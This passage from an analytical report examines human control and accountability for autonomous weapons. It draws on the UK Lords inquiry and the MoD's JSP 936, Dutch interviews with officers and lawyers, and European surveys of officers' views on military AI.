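He did expect designers to simulate the weapon's behaviour and test it extensively before that point, and the forces to train its users, monitor it in service and review it regularly. Commanders would also have to notice when conditions had changed so much that using the weapon might be unlawful, and then choose not to use it. Noticing such a change is probably the hardest of these skills to teach, because an enemy will be trying to hide it.

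Copinger-Symes was a little more cautious. He said that the forces had experience of training people with new equipment but had to keep checking whether their methods were good enough for AI, which most commanders did not grow up with. The most senior officers and officials were meeting scientists and companies every six weeks or so to learn about leading in a digital age. He said that weapons that keep learning after deployment would need checks in the field, and admitted that the forces were "probably not there yet".

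He also said that the army takes legal and ethical training seriously. It begins on a soldier's first day, and the lesson on the law of armed conflict is the only one a junior officer may not delegate. This training matters, but a commander doesn't learn from it how often a particular program mistakes a tractor for a tank. The six-weekly sessions were for senior leaders. A captain with a loitering munition would need to know much more about that weapon, and perhaps less about leadership in a digital age.

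### Who answers for errors

Neither general answered as directly as the Estonian interviewees, who said that the commander who orders the use of the weapon should answer for any crimes that result. Deverell spoke mainly about states and the law. He said that courts and sanctions are ways to seek compliance, but that nobody can be certain they will lead to people being held responsible. When Lord Hamilton mentioned a drone pilot who had killed people at a wedding party in Afghanistan and never faced charges, Deverell said he would need to know the circumstances.

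Copinger-Symes said that when something goes wrong, the forces hold a serious incident review or a service inquiry, work out why, and change what they do. He said that everyone with long service had made mistakes, and that they could sleep at night because they had done everything possible to minimise them.

Such inquiries help prevent further accidents, but finding the cause of an accident doesn't hold anyone responsible for it. The ministry's accident investigators work on a "no-blame" basis, presumably because people talk more freely if they don't expect punishment. A family whose relatives died in a mistaken strike might want to know who was to blame as well as what went wrong.

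Lincoln, the civil servant, stated the ministry's principle that humans will always be accountable for what they do, however technology helps them. He also said that a fully autonomous weapon would be one for which no human was accountable. That nearly solves the accountability gap by definition, but leaves open who would answer for an unexpected failure.

### The committee's report and the government's reply

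The committee published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, a UK Parliament notice from the same day, lists among the main conclusions that the government must turn the words "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice. In February 2024, the Ministry of Defence replied to all 36 conclusions and recommendations. The table lists those most relevant to human control.

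| The committee's view | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Britain should define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control should run through every stage, especially the selection and attack of targets | Agreed, but the controls will vary with the weapon and the setting |
| Operators need to understand a weapon's limits and have the confidence to override it | Agreed, but they need less technical knowledge than an engineer |
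| Accountability cannot pass to a machine | Agreed |
| States should quickly agree an international instrument that bans weapons unable to comply with the law | Existing law already does this |
| The ethics panel should cover autonomous weapons | Its terms of reference already allow this |

The committee and the ministry disagreed most sharply over the ministry's refusal to define autonomous weapons. The committee wanted to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that needs nothing more from its operator after activation to find targets, choose among them and attack them with lethal force. The ministry feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. It also objected that the committee's definition was based on what a weapon could do and left out the limits people place on it.

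The second objection is fair, because the definition does not account for where a commander uses the weapon. But the ministry had another reason to be wary, which it did not give. On a plain reading, the committee's definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode, so if the government had accepted it, the statement that Britain possesses no fully autonomous weapons would have become false.

The ministry went further on training than its witnesses had in September. It was considering a separate trade for military operators of AI, with licences that they would have to renew where appropriate. Their training would cover law and ethics as well as technical skills. The reply also mentions a 2021 exercise in Estonia in which British soldiers tried a machine-learning system that helped with planning. The ministry can learn little from trials of a planning tool about how soldiers would feel about a weapon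 that fires by itself.

### Duties under the 2024 directive

The ministry's attempt to turn its principles into instructions is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A JSP, or joint service publication, contains rules for all the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. In this one, "must" marks an order and "should" marks good practice. It applies to end users of any rank as well as to the people who design and buy AI. Several of its rules would affect a weapon that selects its own targets:

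- Heads of defence organisations must make sure that the commanding officers to whom they give authority are competent and have the resources they need.
- Senior leaders who oversee an AI system must review its ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions.
- For each agreed use, the organisation must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the use changes, it must examine the arrangements again.
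- Operators must know the conditions for which the system was designed. There must also be measures to restrict its behaviour, such as limits on where, when or for what it works.
- If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must stop using it until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

The ministry also calls training critical for operators and for those who decide whether to use a system. They need to learn how it behaves, where it fails and how far to trust it, and they should practise with unusual cases that put the whole team under strain. This addresses the scientists' worry about over-reliance better than anything the two generals said.

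Suppose the artillery officer's munition is approved for use against armoured vehicles in open country. The officer now knows that sending it over a village is a different use, and that someone must review the controls first. If it starts diving at lorries, the unit must stop using it. This is much more helpful than the 2022 phrase alone, but it relies on somebody having already decided what the munition is for, and JSP 936 doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough when making that decision.

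The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it held that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It thought developers could make most ideas acceptable by changing the system or how people use it. This approach encourages engineers to solve problems early. It also leaves commanders with no list of forbidden weapons to check.

JSP 936 spreads responsibility more widely than the Estonian officers did. The ministry says that others besides the operator and the official responsible for safety answer for a system's behaviour. Suppose the munition kills a farmer because its developers included no tractors in its training data. The person in charge of that data could share responsibility with the leader who accepted the risk and the commander who chose the area. This seems fairer than blaming only the commander, who may have had no way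 of knowing that tractors were missing. But each of them can blame the others, which is presumably why the ministry also wants one person to be ultimately responsible, and an analysis showing that there is no accountability gap.

Nine months after refusing to define autonomous weapons, the ministry used JSP 936 to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones, much as it had in 2011 but without requiring the machine to be "self-aware". The distinction was for the purposes of JSP 936 and applied to autonomous systems in general, so the ministry had not formally changed its position on weapons. JSP 936 also covers only systems that use AI, and some autonomous weapons do not.

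The Ministry of Defence admitted that not everything would be in place at once, and called the document an "aiming point or ideal end state". Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan how they will comply. In a 2025 report, the ministry still described Part 1 as its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. The practical guidance, including the method for assessing ethical risk, belongs in Part 2. Part 2 may contain the usable standard that critics had asked for in 2022, but Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*, a web page written in collaboration with the government's defence laboratory, lists it as unavailable to the general public.

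## What Dutch army officers, lawyers and programmers said in 2025

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, examines how the Royal Netherlands Army could keep control of autonomous weapons. It draws on interviews in April and May 2025 with eleven people who work with military autonomy. Ten were policymakers, lawyers, commanders and AI specialists in or close to the Dutch armed forces, and the eleventh was a Ukrainian drone commander. They explained what they would let a weapon do by itself and what worried them about it. Schipper also asked them directly what human control requires, which the earlier Dutch studies had not done. By then the government had promised to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons but had not settled how the army could use less autonomous ones.

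### A ban that spares existing weapons

The promise followed a second report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee that had worked with it in 2015. The government asked for an update in 2020, and a joint committee led by Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant general, delivered it in 2021. The advisers now wanted an explicit treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons. In their view, such weapons already broke international humanitarian law because a machine cannot apply its rules and no human would be applying them. They also wanted more specific rules for partially autonomous weapons, and urged the Netherlands to invest in such weapons because Russia, China and many other countries were doing so.

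It is hard to say what the ban would cover, because the advisers describe fully autonomous weapons in two ways. They adopted a five-level scale of autonomy from Amoroso and Tamburrini and call the fifth level fully autonomous. At that level, a weapon selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set before launch, with no further human involvement. The Harpy, a munition that dates from the 1980s, works this way and would be banned, yet the same report gives it as an example of a partially autonomous weapon. Elsewhere the advisers describe fully autonomous weapons as ones that learn their own rules, which would exclude the Harpy and almost everything else that armed forces now use.

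For partially autonomous weapons, the advisers proposed considering the type of target, the length of the mission, the size of the area, whether civilians or enemy interference are likely, and whether the user understands the weapon and can watch and stop it. They would allow a lot of autonomy against incoming missiles and much less against people. But they disagreed with the ICRC's view that autonomous weapons should never attack people, and thought such attacks on enemy soldiers could be lawful when the risk to civilians was very low.

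Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, told parliament on 17 June 2022 that the government fully accepted the recommendation of a ban. They wanted a definition that excluded the Goalkeeper gun and the Patriot missile but wasn't so narrow that the ban had no practical effect. They declined to define meaningful human control, because a missile approaching a ship on the open sea requires a different degree of control than a chaotic battle in a city. The British Ministry of Defence later made much the same argument to the House of Lords. The Dutch ministers were more specific about software, and wrote that the models and data behind the AI in these weapons must be traceable and explainable "at all times".

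### The oversight framework

Schipper took the interview themes from the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid for checking who or what controls a weapon at each stage. Verdiesen, the army officer behind the Dutch surveys, developed the framework with colleagues and later made it the subject of a doctoral dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024).

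| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: the institutions | Lawyers and political leaders authorise the weapon and set rules | No established process | Investigators and courts review what happened |
| Socio-technical: the people who use the weapon | Operators learn its limits and set boundaries | Operators supervise it and step in | Operators and commanders explain their actions |
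| Technical: the weapon itself | Engineers turn the rules into settings and test them | The system compares its behaviour with its goals | Records show what the system did |

One cell is empty because Verdiesen and her colleagues found no process for an institution to oversee a weapon during use. Most weapons lack such oversight. For example, no independent body watches an infantry soldier fire a rifle, but the soldier can hold fire if a civilian appears and can explain the shot afterwards. The cell below is also empty if a weapon has no link to an operator, because nobody can then supervise it during use.

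The framework is useful as a checklist, but it does not specify how much control is enough, or whether strong control before launch can make up for having none afterwards. Schipper also concludes that it is more useful for finding gaps than for closing them.

### The eleven interviewees

Schipper chose the interviewees for their expertise. Two made policy at the Ministry of Defence, two were legal advisers, four were commanders involved in innovation or in introducing autonomy, and two were military AI specialists. Some had more than one role, including a captain who was also an AI modeller and someone who combined legal work with operational duties in a drone battalion.

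The interviewees are a good source on how the ministry works. If a ministry lawyer says that nobody has decided who should review software updates, one interview is decent evidence, because the lawyer would know and has little reason to make the ministry look unprepared. The interviews are much weaker evidence of what the army as a whole thinks. People whose job is to introduce autonomy have thought about it more than most captains, and some may want it to succeed. The sample also had no category for the ordinary soldiers who would fight beside these weapons. And because the army was still experimenting with autonomy, the interviewees were mostly predicting how it would work.

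It is also hard to tell how many interviewees held each opinion. Schipper gives no numbers when writing that interviewees "largely agree" on some points, and attributes many quotations only to "one interviewee", so three quotations in a row could come from three people or from one. Schipper describes one speaker as an expert from the research organisation TNO and others as former officers now in industry, but the list of participants has no such categories. The ten may therefore include people who no longer serve or never did. Schipper, a civilian, acknowledges that a personal concern with accountability shaped the questions and the interpretation of the answers.

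The Ukrainian commander's answers came from a related study and are not evidence of Dutch opinion. Schipper attributes one statement to this commander, who considered autonomous systems very important but complained about a problem with making them work, not with controlling them. The problem was access to target libraries, the collections of data that teach a program what to look for. Competing manufacturers do not want to share their libraries, and official secrecy can keep civilian developers, who build most of the drones, from using other libraries.

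### The law of war as part of being a soldier

Schipper found that commanders regarded the law of war as more than a set of orders. One said that nobody questions the duty to distinguish legitimate targets, and called it "part of the identity of being a professional soldier". A policymaker started from the same principles, asking what a commander must know to judge whether an attack is lawful, and based the policy on the answer. Another interviewee argued that an army that dropped the law to match Russia would have nothing left to fight for. The thesis does not give this person's role, so the speaker could be the Ukrainian interviewee.

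The Dutch and Estonian officers may differ more in wording than in belief. The Estonians said in 2021 that war tends to negate morality, which sounds like the opposite of what the Dutch officers said, but they also wanted courts to punish war crimes. Officers also have good reason to show their profession at its best when they talk to a civilian researcher about ethics.

The interviewees acknowledged that soldiers sometimes leave things out of their reports because telling the truth can feel like turning in a comrade. Soldiers may sincerely regard the law as part of who they are and still protect each other when something goes wrong. One interviewee mentioned Hawija, the Iraqi town where a Dutch air strike killed civilians in 2015. The first reports had put civilian harm at "none" when the accurate entry was "unknown".

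### Unsettled questions in the legal review

A Dutch advisory committee reviews each new weapon under Article 36, and the defence minister then decides whether the armed forces may use it. The interviewees supported the review but thought much of it was unfinished for weapons that use AI.

A legal expert said it was still undecided which parts of the software the ministry must be able to inspect. Another interviewee said the ministry would not buy a system unless the supplier could show that it was explainable or traceable. This requirement matches the ministers' 2022 promise, but taken literally it could exclude most modern image recognition. One interviewee pointed out that nobody can say exactly how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, produces its result. This person did not want to be the technician who discovers that a school bus has the same headlights as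 a certain tank.

One suggestion was to use a neural network only to recognise objects and to let ordinary if-then rules decide whether to fire. Investigators could then see which rule the weapon followed, but nobody could explain why the network had misidentified an object. For example, if the rule is to fire when the network is at least 97 per cent confident that it sees a tank, and the network is 98 per cent confident that a school bus is a tank, the weapon will follow the rule and destroy the bus.

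The interviewees also wondered what such a percentage means. It differs from the chance that an attack will hit the right target, which also depends on what else is in the area. For example, a program might recognise nine out of ten tanks and mistake one in a hundred civilian vehicles for a tank. In an area with ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it would on average pick out nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. In a second area with only ten civilian vehicles, it would make such a mistake about once in ten missions. The same program could reasonably pass a review for the second area and fail one for the first. This is why the expert from TNO said a review must define when, where and how the army will use the weapon, but the ministry had not yet worked out those uses.

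Developers need to test a program on images that were not used to train it, and one interviewee said the army also had too few images to train and test programs properly. Another asked which set of test images a weapon would have to pass before the ministry could say it can distinguish civilians from soldiers.

Reviewers can check some rules by testing only what the system does, without knowing how its software works. For example, an inspector can check that a drone stays inside its area and breaks off when its confidence is low. Schipper argues that such testing is not enough for choosing targets, because correct answers in one setting do not show that the program will be reliable in another.

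Even a thorough review can go out of date, since a software update may turn a weapon into what one interviewee called "a completely different system". Interviewees thought a significant change would require a new review, and one doubted that anyone would accept a weapon that keeps learning while it operates. The ministry was discussing whether every update should go back to the central committee or whether legal advisers in the units could do a quick check. A central review could leave a useful update unused because only one or two people can approve it. A lawyer in the unit would be faster but under more pressure from a commander who wants the weapon the next day.

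### Why they would not delegate proportionality

One officer said they would accept more civilian harm to eliminate a very important target than a minor one, and that how much is acceptable also depends on the time, the circumstances and experience. The officer said a device "simply cannot" make that assessment. Another interviewee said a device cannot judge unnecessary suffering either, because that takes years of experience and some humanity.

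A military programmer objected that AI is good at finding patterns but bad at reasoning about cause and effect. If someone is moving behind aluminium foil, a well-trained soldier may suspect that an enemy is hiding there, but may also consider that it could be a civilian. A program that has never encountered this situation has no basis for judging who it is.

Better software could overcome the programmer's objection, which is already out of date for AI in general but may still hold for the small recognition programs that fit on a drone. The officer's objection is more lasting if it means that a person must take responsibility for deciding how much civilian harm a target is worth, because greater accuracy does not give a machine the authority to make that decision.

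But this does not mean that a person has to approve every strike, because a commander can sometimes make the judgement before launch. If there are no civilians in the area, there is no civilian harm to weigh. If there is one farmhouse, the commander can decide that no likely target would justify hitting it and program the weapon to stay away. Judging in advance is much harder if the weapon might find either an enemy headquarters or a lorry carrying two soldiers, since a risk to the farmhouse that is acceptable for destroying the headquarters could be excessive for destroying the lorry.

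A policy expert said that staff may have weeks or months to prepare a planned attack, with a lawyer's advice, but in an ambush people at a lower level have to decide quickly and with much less information. Ambushes are also when soldiers would most want a machine to react for them.

### Functions and settings they would hand over

The army has experimented with robots since 2018, when it set up a special unit at its 13 Light Brigade. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a summary of two years of this research, covers military uses, ethics, law and the difficulty a large bureaucracy has keeping up with technology, but not what the soldiers thought of the robots. The Advisory Council on International Affairs says Dutch forces have also tried out Milrem's THeMIS vehicle. Schipper's interviews are a better guide to opinion, although the interviewees discussed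 possible uses rather than a particular trial.

The interviewees wanted autonomy mainly to increase combat power and keep soldiers safe. Remote control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and the army has few people to cover large areas. One thought refusing autonomy would itself be unethical if it meant Dutch troops would be "completely slaughtered".

The interviewees were most comfortable with machines that observe and navigate. They expected autonomous flying drones well before autonomous ground vehicles, because a vehicle in a forest has to deal with trees and ditches, possibly without GPS. They were also following work on swarms, in which one person directs many drones. One interviewee thought the technology was not stable enough, because otherwise it would already have appeared in Ukraine.

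The interviewees were much more cautious about attacks. A technical specialist said that autonomous shooting is not technically difficult, but that using lethal force is a great responsibility that should not be given to a machine, "at least not yet". Another interviewee insisted on keeping a human in the loop because machines cannot identify targets well enough, but admitted that humans sometimes cannot either.

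A former officer who now works in the drone industry said a commander could delegate part of the job by authorising the weapon to attack only certain targets, in a certain area and during a certain time. The commander could also require the weapon to report first and wait for human approval. Another former commander added that a weapon should not attack when its certainty is low, and should check with a person if it has a connection. That rule is sensible if the program measures its own uncertainty accurately, but it would not have protected the school bus, which the program identified as a tank with 98 per cent certainty.

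A legal policymaker said the rules should be stricter the more autonomous a weapon is and the more complex its surroundings are. The policymaker thought Goalkeeper could reasonably fire by itself at sea, where there are few civilians, but a Patriot battery near a populated area would need closer supervision. The policymaker put the chance of a civilian being present on parts of the front in Ukraine at 0.001 per cent, and said a weapon could operate there even if it could not recognise civilians.

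The policymaker was willing to accept the decision to deploy a weapon as a form of human control, at least in some places. This reasoning is close to Roorda's and to the 2021 advice, but it has two weaknesses. The figure of 0.001 per cent was an illustration, and an actual commander would need good intelligence to justify a similar figure. The policymaker also did not mention wounded or surrendering soldiers, whose protection is one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting to ban autonomous attacks on people.

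### One attack at five levels of autonomy

The five-level scale shows which judgements people no longer make as a weapon becomes more autonomous. Suppose a Dutch drone unit hears that an enemy rocket launcher is parked on a track beside a farm. Somebody should judge whether the object is a launcher, whether civilians are nearby, and whether to wait until it drives away.

| What the weapon does | What people judge | What nobody may be judging |
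|---|---|---|
| The operator finds the launcher and fires | All three questions, while looking at the target | Nothing |
| Software marks several vehicles and the operator chooses one | All three questions, for the marked vehicles | Whether the software has missed a safer target |
| Software chooses the launcher and the operator approves the attack | Whether to accept this attack | Whether another target would be better |
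| The weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it | Whether to intervene | All three questions, if the supervisor is too busy or too slow |
| The weapon attacks with no further human involvement | Before launch, whether it could lawfully attack any launcher in the area | All three questions, for this particular launcher |

The most important change comes when the weapon no longer needs approval and attacks unless somebody stops it. A distracted operator or a failed radio link would previously have prevented the attack, but now lets it go ahead. If a child walks out of the farmhouse ten seconds before impact, the supervisor has ten seconds to notice, understand and react.

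Some drones in Ukraine are hard to place on this scale. A person picks the target, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself so that jamming cannot stop it. The ICRC would not count this as an autonomous weapon if the drone only follows the target the person chose. The legal policymaker worried that each manufacturer would extend this stretch further than the one before, from the last mile to the last two and then the last three.

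At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a mile in about a minute and three miles in about three, so a longer distance gives the child more time to walk out of the house. But distance alone may be the wrong basis for a limit. If the launcher drives off and the drone searches for another one, the drone is selecting its own target, even if it has only a few hundred metres left to fly.

### Reporting an attack that nobody decided on

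Dutch commanders have to write an after-action report on every engagement. Sometimes the army also carries out a battle damage assessment, in which people visit the site or study images of it. A military police officer on the mission forwards reports on the use of weapons to the Public Prosecution Service. If there are signs of a crime, the ministry must stop its own investigation and leave the case to the prosecutors.

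This system relies on somebody being able to explain the attack. If an operator fired at the launcher, the report can record what the operator saw and why the attack seemed justified. If the weapon selected the launcher itself, the commander can explain why he or she sent it to that area, but nobody can explain from memory why it attacked that vehicle at that moment. If the vehicle turns out to have been a tractor with a long trailer, an investigator could ask whether the commander should have known there were tractors in the area, but would have to examine the software for the rest of the explanation.

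Several interviewees thought an autonomous weapon's records might be more reliable than human testimony. People remember selectively, especially if they may face punishment, whereas an autonomous weapon needs sensors and can record what they detect. Investigators could replay the mission in a simulator, and the weapon's software could generate part of the report.

A loitering munition destroys itself along with its records, so the interviewees suggested sending a second drone to watch. The army would also need investigators who can read the data, and somebody would have to preserve it. After the Hawija strike, the images from the damage assessment were missing for a time. Even a complete recording might not show why the program mistook a tractor for a launcher.

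### Who would be liable

Some interviewees thought accountability would fail altogether. One said there is still no way to enforce it on autonomous systems. Another argued that criminal law depends on retribution and that neither a machine nor a company can suffer, so a court could ultimately only order a state to pay. A third pointed out that a single weapon may contain software from several companies, which makes it hard to tell whose part went wrong.

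The official view is that people remain liable. The Advisory Council on International Affairs wrote that courts can punish commanders and operators for recklessness, and that developers can be accomplices if they program a weapon to break the law. Companies may have to pay damages, and states are responsible for unlawful attacks by the weapons they use. Hoekstra and Ollongren agreed that individuals and companies could face prosecution or civil claims. The interviewee who thought only the state would pay overlooked these possibilities.

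The two sides are much closer on failures that nobody could have foreseen. In 2015 the advisers wrote that these did not differ fundamentally from the failure of any other weapon. By 2021 they conceded it was "quite possible" that nobody would be legally liable, because everyone involved had done their job properly, though a commander could still face disciplinary measures under military law. One of Schipper's interviewees objected to holding people accountable for what they could not have known, which seems right if accountability means punishment.

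The advisers suggested strict liability instead, under which a state would pay for the damage even if it did nothing wrong. This would help victims and give governments a reason to insist on good testing, but it would require a new treaty, and the ministers promised only to explore it.

Dutch practice already accepts that some civilian deaths lead to no punishment, which weakens the objection about retribution. An interviewee explained that if soldiers attacked a legitimate target and followed all the procedures, the ministry treats the attack as lawful and may offer the family voluntary compensation. A military lawyer in the same study said that every soldier can fire a shot he should not have fired, and that legal action is needed when this becomes excessive. If a carefully tested weapon fails for reasons nobody could have known, perhaps nobody deserves to be punished.

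Autonomy makes it harder to tell an honest failure from a careless one. The commander knows why the weapon was over the farm, someone else chose the 97 per cent threshold, and perhaps only the manufacturer knows which images the program was trained on. Several interviewees therefore wanted the ministry to own the data and algorithms, or at least to be able to test and certify them itself. Otherwise, a prosecutor who suspected the manufacturer would have to rely on it for the evidence.

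## Studies of officers in other European countries, 2022–2026

Researchers in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Norway have asked service personnel about AI or automation, but most did not ask about weapons. The best sample is 134 experienced Finnish officers, who judged statements about AI that manages operations and gives orders. Only a Swedish student thesis compared attacks at different levels of weapon autonomy, and its respondents were future officers. A federation of European soldiers' associations surveyed its members in 2025, but its published results do not mention AI.

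### Six statements for Finnish officers

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard. Officers at this level have usually served for ten to fifteen years. The results probably represent this group fairly well, but they can't be extended to the conscripts and reservists who would make up most of Finland's army in a war.

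The officers rated six statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree):

1. Advanced AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers".
2. The use of AI "should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring tasks".
3. "I could directly rely on the common operational picture" that an AI system produces. This is the shared map of where friendly and enemy forces are.
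4. Cyber and electronic warfare have significantly changed the character of war.
5. Armed forces should refrain from cyber operations if they do not know the precise consequences.
6. A war in cyberspace alone is possible in the near future.

None of these mentions an autonomous weapon. The first comes closest, but the operation could as easily be a supply run as an attack. The first also combines two ideas, since an officer might let a program manage an operation but not let it give orders to soldiers.

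The officers were asked to assume that the law allowed what each statement described and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This helps separate their own judgement from the legal question. But it may also have made them more likely to agree with the statements, and an officer who agreed under these assumptions might refuse in practice if a military lawyer objected.

### What the Finnish officers wrote about lethal force

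About 68 per cent of the respondents added comments, and those on the first statement were the most relevant to weapons. Many wrote that AI cannot and should not make decisions for people, especially decisions that affect lives, involve lethal force or carry legal liability. Several added that responsibility for lethal force should always lie with a human, for ethical reasons and because of criminal law. The statement had not mentioned lethal force, so the officers who raised it presumably thought it important. The comments do not show how many of the other respondents agreed.

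Some officers could imagine AI giving orders. One argument was that AI could give an order as well as a person when there is practically only one thing to do. Another suggestion was that AI might command autonomous systems but not people.

That last suggestion makes the scores hard to interpret. An officer who believes soldiers should not take orders from a program might reject the first statement, yet accept a program sending four armed drones into a valley with orders to attack any tanks they find. The low score would look like caution about autonomy, even though the officer accepts a machine attacking on another machine's orders.

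Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop". They also describe officers who want a human "in the loop" to make the final decision, which is a stricter requirement. None of the six statements required officers to choose between the two.

The researchers add that a human still makes the decision, because a commander chooses whether to use an AI-operated weapon. This is their own argument, not a finding about the officers, and it is similar to the Dutch government's argument that humans exercise control through the decision to deploy a weapon.

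### Changes between 2023 and 2025

Answers to the second statement changed markedly. In autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limiting it to routine tasks would only give the enemy an advantage. Officers who favoured limits cited the current state of AI and the human ability to think in new ways.

The two rounds presumably reached different classes of students, so the change does not show that individual officers changed their minds. Both rounds came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion alone cannot explain the change. The later class may have been reacting to how the war had developed, to better AI, or to both. An officer who rejects a limit to "routine data collection" may want planning software but not a weapon that selects its own targets.

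Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives its adversary significant advantages. One of Schipper's interviewees had argued nearly the opposite, that an army that stopped following the law to match Russia would have nothing left to fight for. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the Finnish officers answered on the assumption that the law permitted the technology. Their answers do not show that they would break the law to keep up with Russia.

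### Trust and uncertainty

The third statement is about information, but it also matters for human control. Many officers said they would rely on an AI-generated picture only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than one person because it can combine far more data. Others wanted a human to interpret the result.

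An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters may know the target only as a symbol on that picture, so anyone who insists on human approval should also care where the information comes from.

In their comments on cyber operations, officers also discussed how much a commander must know beforehand. Some said nobody knows the full consequences of an artillery strike either, and that the usual checks (identifying the target, estimating damage to bystanders and assessing the risk) were sufficient. They would accept more uncertainty when defending the state's existence than when attacking. Officers could apply the same reasoning to sending out an autonomous weapon, but the survey had no question about this.

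Most respondents agreed that cyber and electronic warfare had changed the character of war, but they were sharply divided over the idea of a war fought only in cyberspace. Neither result measures their views on who should control a weapon.

### Swedish officers and future officers

For the Swedish thesis *Autonomins baksida* ("The downside of autonomy"), future officers read two invented scenarios, based on the legal principles of distinction and proportionality, in which ethically problematic attacks affect civilians. For each scenario, they judged attacks by weapons with different degrees of autonomy. The more autonomous the weapon, the less ethically defensible they considered the attack.

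This finding agrees with the Dutch experiment of 2017, in which defence staff were also less comfortable with the autonomous drone. The Swedish study has the same weakness, because both of its scenarios describe attacks that harm civilians.

However, each Dutch respondent read about only one drone, while the Swedish respondents judged several degrees of autonomy within the same scenario. The Swedish design removes the risk that one group happens to be stricter than another, but it also makes the study's purpose easy to guess. Respondents who notice that only the autonomy changes may feel that their answers should change too.

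Like the Dutch experts' ranking of 2022, the Swedish result is a comparison and does not show which attacks the respondents found acceptable.

A master's thesis from the Swedish Defence University, *Potential AI Application In The Swedish Army*, examined how army officers described AI in general. The officers were partly positive, but also sceptical and afraid that too much faith in technology would lead to its destructive use. They contrasted AI's rationality with human rationality and described war as a social process that is not rational. Some of the Estonian interviewees had similarly called war a struggle between human wills.

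The thesis interprets these accounts using ideas about love, trust and the holiness of human life. It warns that greater use of AI could make war seem meaningless and people indifferent to suffering. The framework is unusual, and it is hard to tell how much of the warning comes from the officers. An officer who fears that AI will make life seem less valuable might object to targeting software as strongly as to an autonomous weapon.

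### German soldiers and an AI assistant

Helmut Schmidt University's *Finaler Bericht zur KI Befragung 2024* (2025) reports on a survey whose respondents included 24 soldiers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. The soldiers were all psychology students under 30 at the university, which belongs to the Bundeswehr, and none had leadership experience. The university and the Armed Forces Office ran the survey in May 2024, mainly to test a new questionnaire.

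The soldiers read about four possible uses of AI. One, a "military command assistant", collects information for commanders and "sets out options for action and calculates their probabilities of success and failure". It can also simulate attacks and predict military and civilian casualties. The other three are transport and logistics, choosing recruits, and psychological counselling. The table gives numbers of soldiers, calculated from the published percentages.

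| Task | AI would do it better | AI should have full responsibility | Favour developing such an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Military command assistant | 9 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Choosing recruits | 9 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Psychological counselling | 5 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

Even in a group this small, the gap between transport and the other tasks is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between two soldiers and four is not. Ten soldiers opposed giving the command assistant full responsibility, and twelve chose the middle of the scale. When they imagined themselves as the commander, four would trust its decisions, six would not, and fourteen were in the middle. Their indecision is reasonable, since none of them had ever commanded anyone.

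No scenario involved a weapon that fires by itself. The command assistant would work in the earlier phases of the targeting cycle, where staff compare options and estimate civilian harm. The self-driving vehicles in the transport scenario carry supplies.

The questionnaire's definition of AI would be a problem even in a survey about weapons, because it excludes programs that follow fixed if-then rules, however complex. A ship's gun that fires according to such rules would not count as AI, although the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon. A soldier could therefore oppose all AI weapons under this definition without objecting to a gun that fires by itself.

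*A survey about the consequences of automation in the Norwegian Armed Forces*, by Norway's defence research institute, FFI, is even less related to the subject. FFI surveyed the navy, the cyber defence force and the centre for personnel and conscription about the skills that digitalisation and automation would make important in 15 years. A sailor may expect to need programming skills because ships will be more automated, and still dislike the idea of automated fire.

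### Two questions that look alike

The Finnish and German results are not directly comparable, although both surveys asked soldiers about giving AI a large role in command. The Finns judged whether AI "could independently manage" a limited operation and give orders to soldiers, while the Germans judged whether AI should be "100 per cent" responsible for the command assistant's task of informing and advising.

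Suppose one officer thinks a program should do all the work of preparing options, but only people should give orders. This officer would agree with the German statement and disagree with the Finnish one. A second officer would let a program run a resupply mission and tell the drivers where to go, but would never rely on it alone to predict civilian deaths. This officer would disagree with the German statement and agree with the Finnish one. If the first officer were German and the second Finnish, the results would show two enthusiasts. If they swapped countries, the same views would make both look like sceptics.

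Asking whether AI could do something also differs from asking whether it should, since an officer may believe that AI could manage an operation but think it would be wrong to let it. The Finnish survey ruled out legal objections in advance. Its respondents had at least ten years' service, while the German respondents were students. Turunen and Keinonen warn that differences in wording, military education and culture prevent a direct comparison with American and Australian studies.

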